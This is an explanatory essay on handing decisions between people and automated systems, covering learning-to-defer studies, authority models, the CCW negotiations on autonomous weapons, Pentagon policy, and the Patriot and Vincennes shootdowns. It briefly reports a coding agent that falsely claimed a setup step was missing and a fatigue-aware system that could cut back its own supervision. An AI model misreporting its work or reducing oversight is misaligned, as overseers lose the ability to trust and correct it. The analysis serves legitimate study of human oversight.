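Recent research no longer assumes that the person is equally reliable all day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. They trained a system to allow for such changes and tested it on images of animals and vehicles, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people. It was right 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more often than a system that ignored time. Replaying the three people's actual answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance. The system did almost as well without feedback on whether the person had been right, so most of the improvement came from learning when in a session each person's accuracy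 changed.

Handing cases to a person may itself cause fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), by Mou and colleagues, simulates people who warm up at first and then become less reliable with each case they receive. A robot that asks about every doubtful approach in the morning may therefore get worse answers in the afternoon. A system that adjusts for fatigue takes over more cases when it judges that the person is tired, so a mistaken system could reduce the supervision it most needs. Mou and colleagues want experts to keep the power to override it, and call for tests with real clinicians before any high-stakes use.

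The person may also be busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several software agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent with plenty of other work can gain by asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. A robot with somebody in front of it usually has no other work to do, so it can ask early only if it notices trouble while that person is still some distance away. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) uses a rule that compares handing over now with handing over one step later, so that the system can call for help before the situation becomes critical.

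*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) considers the same choice from the supervisor's side. A coding agent failed to read a file because it used the wrong path, and later reported that a setup step was missing even though it had already seen it. After the first error, the supervisor could have taken over, checked later claims more carefully or let the agent continue. The best choice depends partly on whether one error makes another more likely. A warehouse guard who has just seen a near miss faces the same uncertainty.

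A person who takes over from a robot does not always choose a better action. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote robot control supervised simulated robots on three tasks and intervened when they thought a robot was failing or making too little progress. The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The robots were still in training, so a fully trained one would probably be harder to improve on. A deferral rule that assumes every handover leads to the right action will hand over too many decisions.

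### Who should have the last word

The guard's error rate may depend on who has authority. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) studied this with an economic model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An owner needs a decision, and an employee and an AI each look for a good option. The AI finds the owner's favourite with probability E. The employee finds her own favourite with a probability equal to the effort she makes, but other things being equal, she prefers to make less effort. Her favourite gives the owner a fraction α of the value of the owner's best outcome, and the owner's favourite gives her a fraction β of the value of hers.

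Whoever has authority chooses if they have found an option, and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation. If the employee has authority, her gain from extra effort is proportional to 1 − Eβ. If the AI has authority, her work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so her gain is proportional to 1 − E, which is smaller when β is below 1. She therefore tries harder when she has authority. In both arrangements she tries less as the AI improves, and may "fall asleep at the wheel".

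The table applies the simplest version of the model to a guard with α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. The best possible result for the owner is 1.

| How often the AI finds the best option | Guard's effort if the AI decides | Owner's result | Guard's effort if the guard decides | Owner's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
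| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.92 |

If the AI is right 80% of the time, the owner does better to leave authority with the guard than to give it to the AI, but would do better still without the AI. The AI should decide once it is reliable enough, and always when E is at least as large as α. These figures overstate how well the guard performs, because in this version she never fails when she works alone.

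Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI that an owner might want. A "replacement" AI decides by itself and should be as good as possible. An "augmentation" AI advises an employee who keeps authority, and it should also be as good as possible if better advice barely affects her effort. The other two are deliberately worse than they could be. An "unreliable" AI has authority but fails often enough that the employee still makes an effort. An "antagonistic" AI advises an employee who has authority, but is biased towards options she dislikes so that she works harder to avoid them.

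Making a safety system worse on purpose would be hard to defend to someone it had injured. An owner could instead have the guard do part of the job without the machine. The model also treats inattention as a choice that incentives can change, but the studies of supervisors suggest that much of it is involuntary. The model's more useful lesson for the warehouse is that a guard's error rate may change once the robot arrives, so the company should measure it again with authority divided between guard and robot as it will be in practice.

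### Where the calculation fails

A rare catastrophe can outweigh all the other harms in the total. Suppose the robot could drive into a loaded shelf and bring it down on several people, which no guard would do, and that this counts as 50,000 units of harm. After 10,000 approaches without such an accident, by the rule of three, there could still be three in the next 10,000, which would add 150,000 to a total of 800. The company would need nearly seven million approaches without one to bring the addition below the machine's lead of 220. Since no warehouse can run that trial, the company would have to justify delegation by how the robot is engineered, for example with a top speed too low to bring down a shelf.

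Shared errors cause problems in both testing and use. Confidence limits assume that trials are independent. If the 300 trials were 30 situations repeated ten times each, and identical software behaved identically every time, the company has only 30 independent trials. The upper limit of the miss rate is then 25.6% and the machine's total is 1,581. In use, a shared error could cause many injuries at once, and the expected total does not show how many because it is an average.

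One machine's errors can also cause errors in others, as when a robot drops a crate and the next one swerves around it into a walkway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this for software agents whose mistakes spread through unreviewed actions. If the harm from one unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of all actions. If the harm is 80% of that cost, the cheapest policy is to review almost all of them. If errors did not spread, reviewing nothing would be cheapest in both cases. The model assumes that reviewers catch every error in the actions they review, so real supervisors would prevent less harm than it predicts.

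Past error rates are misleading when an opponent adapts. The robot misses 10% of dangers that arise by accident, but a saboteur who finds a blind spot will use it every time. If all ten dangerous approaches exploited it, the machine would miss them all and its total would be 5,300. A company that expects opponents should pay people to try to defeat the robot, and use the miss rate they achieve in the calculation. It also has to protect the robot's settings. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* counts detection thresholds among the parts of a system that an attacker may try to reach, and a raised threshold would make the robot miss dangers that nobody had disguised.

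The right choice can change with conditions even when the machine's error rates stay the same. If only five approaches in 10,000 were dangerous, the person's total would be about 520 and the machine's about 550. Moving the robot to a quieter warehouse could therefore make delegation harmful, because the robot would still make needless stops but have fewer dangers to prevent. The approved operating conditions should include how often danger arises.

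Finally, some people reject the exchange of 500 stops for one miss, perhaps because the warehouse's owner pays for the stops while its workers suffer the injuries, or because they think nobody should put a price on an injury. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) discusses a method that avoids pricing a handover, which is useful when handovers and errors are measured in different units. Someone sets the highest acceptable average risk for the cases the machine decides, and the machine then decides as many cases as it can within that limit. Franc and colleagues prove that the best way to do this is again to let the machine decide the cases whose expected risk is below a threshold. Workers may find it easier to take part in an argument about acceptable risk than in one about prices. The method doesn't answer the objection that a machine should not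 make the decision however low the risk.

### A threshold or a prohibition

Designers of software agents often combine calculation with fixed rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent hand over to a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. An irreversible action goes to a person even if the agent is 99.9% sure. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) builds on older systems that compared the expected utility of acting, asking and doing nothing, but it forbids an agent to act outside its own system when its authorisation is unknown. The agent may still ask for permission.

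A threshold allows delegation as soon as the evidence supports it. In the warehouse, a permanent ban on automatic stopping would add 220 units of harm for every 10,000 approaches if the machine's estimated error rates are right. But thresholds depend on numbers that an interested party can influence. The company whose robot failed after 100 trials could make it pass by counting a miss as 1,200 units of harm instead of 500, which would also make the company appear more concerned about injuries. The person's total would then be 2,420, above the machine's cautious total of 2,392. Someone other than the company should therefore set the harm values before seeing the test results.

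A ban on letting a robot make a decision requires no estimate of error rates, and an inspector can check whether the robot obeys it. A ban is therefore better than a calculation when the estimates would be guesses, because the decision hardly ever arises, the worst outcome is too rare to test for, or an opponent will look for weaknesses. All three are true of the decision to use a patrol robot's stun gun. A ban also suits objections that don't depend on results, such as the argument that letting machines kill people violates human dignity. A ban imposed because evidence is missing should state what evidence would end it, so that it doesn't stay in force after that evidence is found.

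A general ban on irreversible actions works less well for robots than for software, because a robot that waits for approval before braking may crush someone. The ban therefore has to be limited to particular actions, such as restarting while someone is within reach, so that the robot is still free to stop.

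## Rules for decisions to use lethal force

The law of armed conflict imposes duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. It sets no acceptable error rate for weapons and contains no general ban on letting a machine choose a target. For more than a decade, states have argued over whether people who delegate that choice can still fulfil their duties, and whether a new treaty is needed.

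A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare. A commander has a drone that can circle over a valley for two hours, recognise tanks in its camera images and attack them. The valley contains a village, a road and probably several enemy tanks. The commander can have the drone send her a picture before each attack and wait for her approval. Or she can set the area, the time limit and the type of target, and let the drone select and attack individual targets without her approval.

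### What the law requires of an attacker

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out three principles. The United States and Turkey have not joined it, but the basic principles also bind states under customary international law.

**Distinction** means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. When in doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. A tank is military by nature, but a school becomes a military objective only if, for example, troops fire from its windows. Software that recognises shapes can therefore find tanks much more easily than it can tell whether a school has lost its protection. Even with tanks, it must not attack a crew that is climbing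 out to surrender.

**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks in Geneva, Singapore's delegation stressed that the test is forward-looking and does not demand perfect prediction. The commander can therefore weigh harm against advantage before she launches the drone, but her forecast may go out of date. If refugees start down the road after ninety minutes, an attack she judged proportionate may no longer be proportionate, even though the drone is working as intended.

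**Precaution** requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to warn civilians where circumstances allow. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is the hardest to reconcile with delegation. Nobody can call back an artillery shell either, but much more can change in the valley during an autonomous weapon's two-hour flight than during a shell's short one. To meet the duty, the commander needs a working link to the weapon and someone watching, software that detects refugees and holds fire, or a weapon with a much shorter flight.

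Britain's delegation told the same meeting that Article 57 of the protocol, which covers precautions, requires judgements about expected effects and military advantage. Armed forces then put those judgements into practice by controlling the weapon and how and where they use it. The ICRC's delegation went further and said that the law does not necessarily require people to control the weapon itself, but does require them to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

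Even the ICRC, which wants a new treaty, therefore does not argue that existing law requires a person to approve every strike. A single judgement before launch could cover the whole two-hour flight if the flight counts as one attack. But if each tank counts as a separate attack, the commander needs some basis for judging each one, and she may not know where the tanks will be.

### The draft of December 2025

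The main forum for this argument is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems, without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round of talks.

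The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person sets the parameters of its targets, as when a commander tells a drone to look for tanks. It also counts if someone uses it only to injure people or destroy objects.

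The draft prohibits weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and any use whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. Other uses need "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures that would affect the drone as follows.

| Measure in the draft | What it could mean for the drone |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | A named officer decides whether the mission is lawful |
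| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Tanks only, for two hours, in one valley, with at most four attacks |
| No significant change to the mission by the system without human intervention, including through real-time learning | The drone cannot add trucks to its list of targets |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself | The commander can switch it off, or it disarms itself after two hours |
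| A defined perimeter and use only against military objects | It cannot pursue a tank out of the valley or target people |

These measures are meant to keep the drone's behaviour within what the commander considered before launch, without requiring her to approve each attack. Some of the limits are loose, though. A drone that disarms itself after two hours satisfies the measure on deactivation even if nobody can stop it earlier to protect the refugees. The draft also sets no maximum area or duration, so the only objection to a limit of two months and a whole province would be that nobody could adequately anticipate the effects.

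Under other provisions, before deploying a weapon, states should test it in realistic conditions, train its operators, reduce automation bias and review modifications that significantly affect how it selects targets. People remain responsible throughout, because they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

### What changed by September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, examines the new definition of these systems. A system's components no longer have to be "functionally integrated", only "operating together". The system must also be able to find, choose and attack targets by itself "in a way that results in loss of life".

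Sari argues that the looser connection between components could widen the definition considerably. In a modern network, one sensor may spot the tank, a separate computer may confirm it and whichever weapon is nearest may fire. Any of these components might be part of an autonomous weapon one day but not the next. States could then have to legally review equipment they have never regarded as a weapon. The chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old.

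The definition also excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide both the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. In a United Nations transcript, the chair clarified that a "specific group of targets" means a group those people have identified, such as a particular formation. A commander who picks out three tanks beside a mill has chosen a specific group, but if she tells the drone to attack any tank in the valley, she has chosen a class, and the weapon remains within the definition.

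One delegation wanted to remove the condition about timing. It argued, in another United Nations transcript, that the critical judgement is the choice of target, which a person has already made by then. But timing affects proportionality, which is a good reason to keep weapons that choose when to strike within the rules. If a commander chooses a particular truck and leaves the timing to the drone, a strike that might be lawful on an empty road might be unlawful when the truck is beside a school bus.

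The phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement". Israel had objected that the older phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Portugal argued that control must be inherently human. Britain supported the change and answered that complying with the law may also require other kinds of control. Singapore opposed a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout an operation, because air defences may have only seconds to respond.

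The acceptance of indirect control matters more than the new word order. Bangladesh had warned that allowing people to exercise control "directly or indirectly" could make their involvement merely remote or procedural. After the adoption, Italy still said that people exercise human judgement and control directly or indirectly. The commander who chooses a valley and a time limit exercises indirect control. An official who approved the drone's software a year earlier may also exercise indirect control, despite knowing nothing about the village.

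Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Russia, the United States and other states had weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch also objected that the text now covers only international humanitarian law. The chair later described the standard for control slightly more broadly, as compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict.

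The day before the text was adopted, the chair removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. He left the matter to any future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

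It is less clear which practical limits remain in the adopted report. 日本時事新聞 lists appropriate limits on the scale of an operation, including types of target, duration and area, and the ability to stop or neutralise a weapon where feasible. It does not mention a limit on the number of engagements, which the ICRC and several states had asked the chair to restore during the final week. The limit on self-modification also appears to have been weakened or removed. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had praised a provision that only a human could change a weapon's target and mission parameters. A week after the adoption, France said limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters were among the elements missing from the report.

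### Binding rules or existing law

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and restricts the rest. In August, it had supported both a ban on uses whose effects attackers cannot anticipate and limit, and requirements for predictability and traceability (ICRC, 2026). After the group dropped those requirements, the ICRC complained that the adopted text did little more than confirm general principles. It also wants autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. The drone could then attack tanks, but not a farmhouse it had classified as being used by soldiers.

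Austria also wants binding rules and maintains that humans must always remain in control. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegation argued that different national interpretations could undermine the law. The delegation added that another round of discussion would not resolve the issues the experts had failed to settle.

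The United States prefers a non-binding text. In a working paper of 4 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, it argued that states could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal restrictions. This position allows for considerable practical detail, and in September the US delegation had called for more work on how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons.

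Russia holds that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI. At the preparatory meeting, its delegation accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. The delegation saw no convincing arguments for additional bans or restrictions, and said the weapons had considerable advantages.

Turkey joined the consensus in September but put its conditions on record. Its delegation said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It read "must" as restating only obligations each state already has. Turkey also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

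The United States and Russia both expect supporters of restrictions to prove their case, which reverses the presumption that people should decide. This is normal in treaty debates, since states are generally free to do what no rule forbids. But each use of a weapon must still be lawful, so a state that relies on existing law needs evidence that its commanders can anticipate and limit what the weapon does, even if no treaty specifies how to collect that evidence.

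The strongest practical argument against a treaty is that the states with the most advanced weapons may stay out of it. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join. A voluntary text might attract more of those states, but they could easily abandon it. Supporters of a treaty can point to the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before anyone had used such weapons and which had 111 parties by May 2026.

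### The November 2026 Review Conference

Support for negotiations had grown before the conference. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters, 70 of them members of the CCW.

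On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority, but a single state can block a decision in the CCW.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. 日本時事新聞 compared the proposals with the result.

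| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| **Decision adopted** | **Instrument whose legal nature remains open** | **Report in 2028** | **10 days a year** |

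The conference endorsed the September text and gave the experts two years to turn its elements into an instrument, though the word "negotiate" does not appear in the mandate. In their report, the experts must recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. They will again work by consensus, so any member that opposes binding rules can block a recommendation in favour of them.

The legal news site JURIST reported that Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both judgements are reasonable. The experts previously had to collect elements for an instrument, and now they must write it. But until states agree otherwise, the September text does not legally require anyone to limit where or how long the commander's drone may search.

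### The Pentagon's own rule

The US Department of Defense set out its internal policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not fix those levels, which can vary with the weapon, the target and the setting.

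Designers must also ensure that a weapon completes its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further human input. The directive requires realistic testing, training and controls that operators can readily understand.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must approve it again before the armed forces field it. These officials approve a type of weapon and its intended use, not individual attacks.

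The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against urgent or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic jamming

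The commander's drone would need the review if it chose tanks by itself, but not if it could attack only tanks she had picked out. Exempting defensive weapons makes sense when the target is an incoming missile and delay could be fatal. The exemption is harder to justify on the grounds that the danger is small, because a system that mistakes an airliner for a missile could kill hundreds of people.

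In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review requirements, but not the legal review. The directive is department policy, so the executive branch can change it without asking Congress.

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic raised the question of whether a supplier may impose stricter conditions. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September.

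*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic's condition would have excluded uses that the directive permits after review. The government's objection was therefore about who sets the limit as well as how strict it should be.

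### Nuclear launch

American policy is much stricter about nuclear weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The following month, Congress stated as policy in its annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

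Some legislators wanted an enforceable ban. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which Congress did not pass. The bill would have prohibited federal spending on autonomous systems that launch nuclear weapons, or select targets for a launch, without meaningful human control.

A ban on delegating nuclear launch decisions to autonomous systems is better than a calculated threshold for allowing it, because nobody can collect a record of real launches and one error could kill millions of people. Waiting could also be disastrous if an attack were under way, but a country whose forces can survive a first strike has less need to decide within minutes.

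A rule requiring human approval gives little protection if a president sees only a computer's warning of incoming missiles and has five minutes to respond. A useful rule would also require independent evidence that the attack is real.

### Approval of each strike, or limits beforehand

The rules set quite different thresholds for the decision to fire.

| Rule | Must a person approve each strike? | Main limits set beforehand | Legal force |
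|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | No, if people can anticipate and limit the effects of the attack | Whatever distinction, proportionality and precaution require in the circumstances | Binding on its parties |
| December 2025 draft | No | Target type, duration, area, number of engagements and self-modification | None |
| September 2026 text | No; control can be indirect | Target type, duration and area | None |
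| Directive 3000.09 | No, for autonomous weapons that pass review or are exempt | Time and area consistent with the commander's intentions | US department policy |
| US nuclear policy | Yes | Human action at every critical step | Policy statements |

The law relies on forecasts, so one test for limits on conventional weapons is whether they are tight enough that what the commander expected before launch is still likely to be true when the drone fires.

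Suppose groups of civilians enter the valley at random, once every 20 hours on average. The chance that at least one group arrives within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/20), which is about 0.8% for a ten-minute flight, 10% for two hours and 91% for two days. A commander who checked the valley carefully before launch could reasonably rely on her judgement for ten minutes. After two days it would be nearly worthless, even though the two-day flight also has a time limit.

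Having the commander approve each strike could make the longer flight acceptable, but only if she sees a current picture that would show the civilians and has time to study it. If the link is poor, a shorter flight may protect the civilians better than asking her to approve strikes she cannot properly assess.

Time limits do not help if the drone misidentifies its targets from the start. If its software mistakes tractors for tanks, the drone could attack every tractor in the valley within ten minutes. Limiting the drone to one attack before it must report back would give the commander a chance to discover the mistake before the drone destroyed a second tractor.

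## What happened when weapons took over part of the decision

For more than forty years, armed forces have delegated some decisions to fire, mainly to weapons that shoot down missiles. In 1980 the US Navy installed the first Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range. The gun finds, evaluates and engages targets by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed them, according to the US Navy fact sheet *MK 15*. The crew decide when to switch on automatic fire and can order the gun to hold fire.

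Once the gun is in automatic mode, the operator has hardly any time to object. Military Machine, an enthusiasts' website, puts the time available against a low-flying missile at seconds rather than minutes. That is consistent with the missile's speed, since one flying just below the speed of sound covers two kilometres in about six seconds. Drivers in simulators took nearly half that time just to respond to a handover, without having to identify an incoming threat.

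Patriot, a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, gives its crew more choice. Engineers program the criteria it uses to classify objects, and commanders set the rules for firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes the crew can choose between. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

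Most states accept this kind of delegation against missiles. Nobody is aboard a missile, and the delay a person adds makes interception less likely, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains. Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and criticises how the army used it, still thinks automatic fire is necessary against a salvo large enough to overwhelm a crew. These arguments assume that the target has been correctly identified as a missile.

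### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, the symbol on the battery's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the Patriot crew. The battery sent a signal to check whether the object was friendly and got no reply. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired the missile.

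The inquiry found faults almost everywhere it looked:

- Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used.
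- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat, because transponders sometimes fail and a battery then needs another way to recognise friendly aircraft.

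According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, but Hawley's account implies that batteries were already using automatic mode. In either case, the crew had little to contribute to the decision, because most of what they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misclassified it.

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. While searching for the supposed ballistic missile, the Patriot missile's seeker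 found a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile killed the pilot, Nathan White.

An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, agreed. "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," he said in a *Washington Post* article that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

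The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, supplied the figures that come closest to an error rate. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, certainly hitting eight and probably the ninth. It also shot down two friendly aircraft it had mistaken for missiles, so 18% of its 11 engagements were errors. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the rate was only about one mistaken shootdown in 20,000 sorties. Reducing the share of mistaken engagements to 1% would have required a rate of about one in 450,000. The designers had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but the army used it in a sky where almost everything was friendly. Real threats were rarer there, which made the same machine a worse choice, as happened with the robot moved to a quieter warehouse.

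Even these figures are weak evidence. The 95% Wilson interval for two errors in 11 engagements runs from 5% to 48%, and the engagements were not independent, because commanders changed the procedure after the first shootdown.

The board recommended giving operators more control, along with better identification and safe return corridors for aircraft. The US Air Force went further and forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot defended, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

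The general in charge of air defence was concerned about "unwarranted trust in automation", which Hawley had warned the army about in 1992. The general's concern led to a review by Hawley's laboratory, described in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. He asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Crews have since learned to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that their training was not much longer and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

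### Correct data, misread by people

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately. US Department of Defense investigators recovered the ship's data tapes and compared them with what the crew remembered (*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988).

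| | On the tapes | What the crew told the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Rising steadily, to about 13,500 feet | Falling, in the last half-minute before he decided to fire |
| Transponder | Only an ordinary code that any aircraft can send | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner on his display as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds the display stayed set to receive replies from around the airport, which military aircraft also used. He announced that the airliner was an F-14. From then on, the officer who relayed information to the captain appears to have interpreted what he saw to fit that identification. Navy doctors called this "scenario fulfillment". Another officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge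 him.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds, more than three times as long as the crew that shot down the Tornado, although his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. He also waited until the aircraft was well within 15 miles. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it gave the captain's crew time to add a false report that the aircraft was descending.

The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer alone, but the case doesn't simply show that machines judge better than people. The Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin study of West Point cadets describes the crew as having rejected a correct identification, but nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. It supplied an altitude and a code, and a person had to infer the rest. A program that held fire on every climbing aircraft with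 an ordinary code would also have held fire on an attacker that climbed and sent such a code.

The investigation cleared the crew of culpable conduct. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the false reports were not decisive, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had ignored its warnings. Under standing orders, the crew had labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" before anyone mentioned an F-14. The US military was judging its own officers, so its conclusions about blame deserve more caution than its tapes. Still, Crowe's argument suggests that a rule set in advance had already made much of the decision, by requiring the crew to presume the airliner hostile until shown otherwise.

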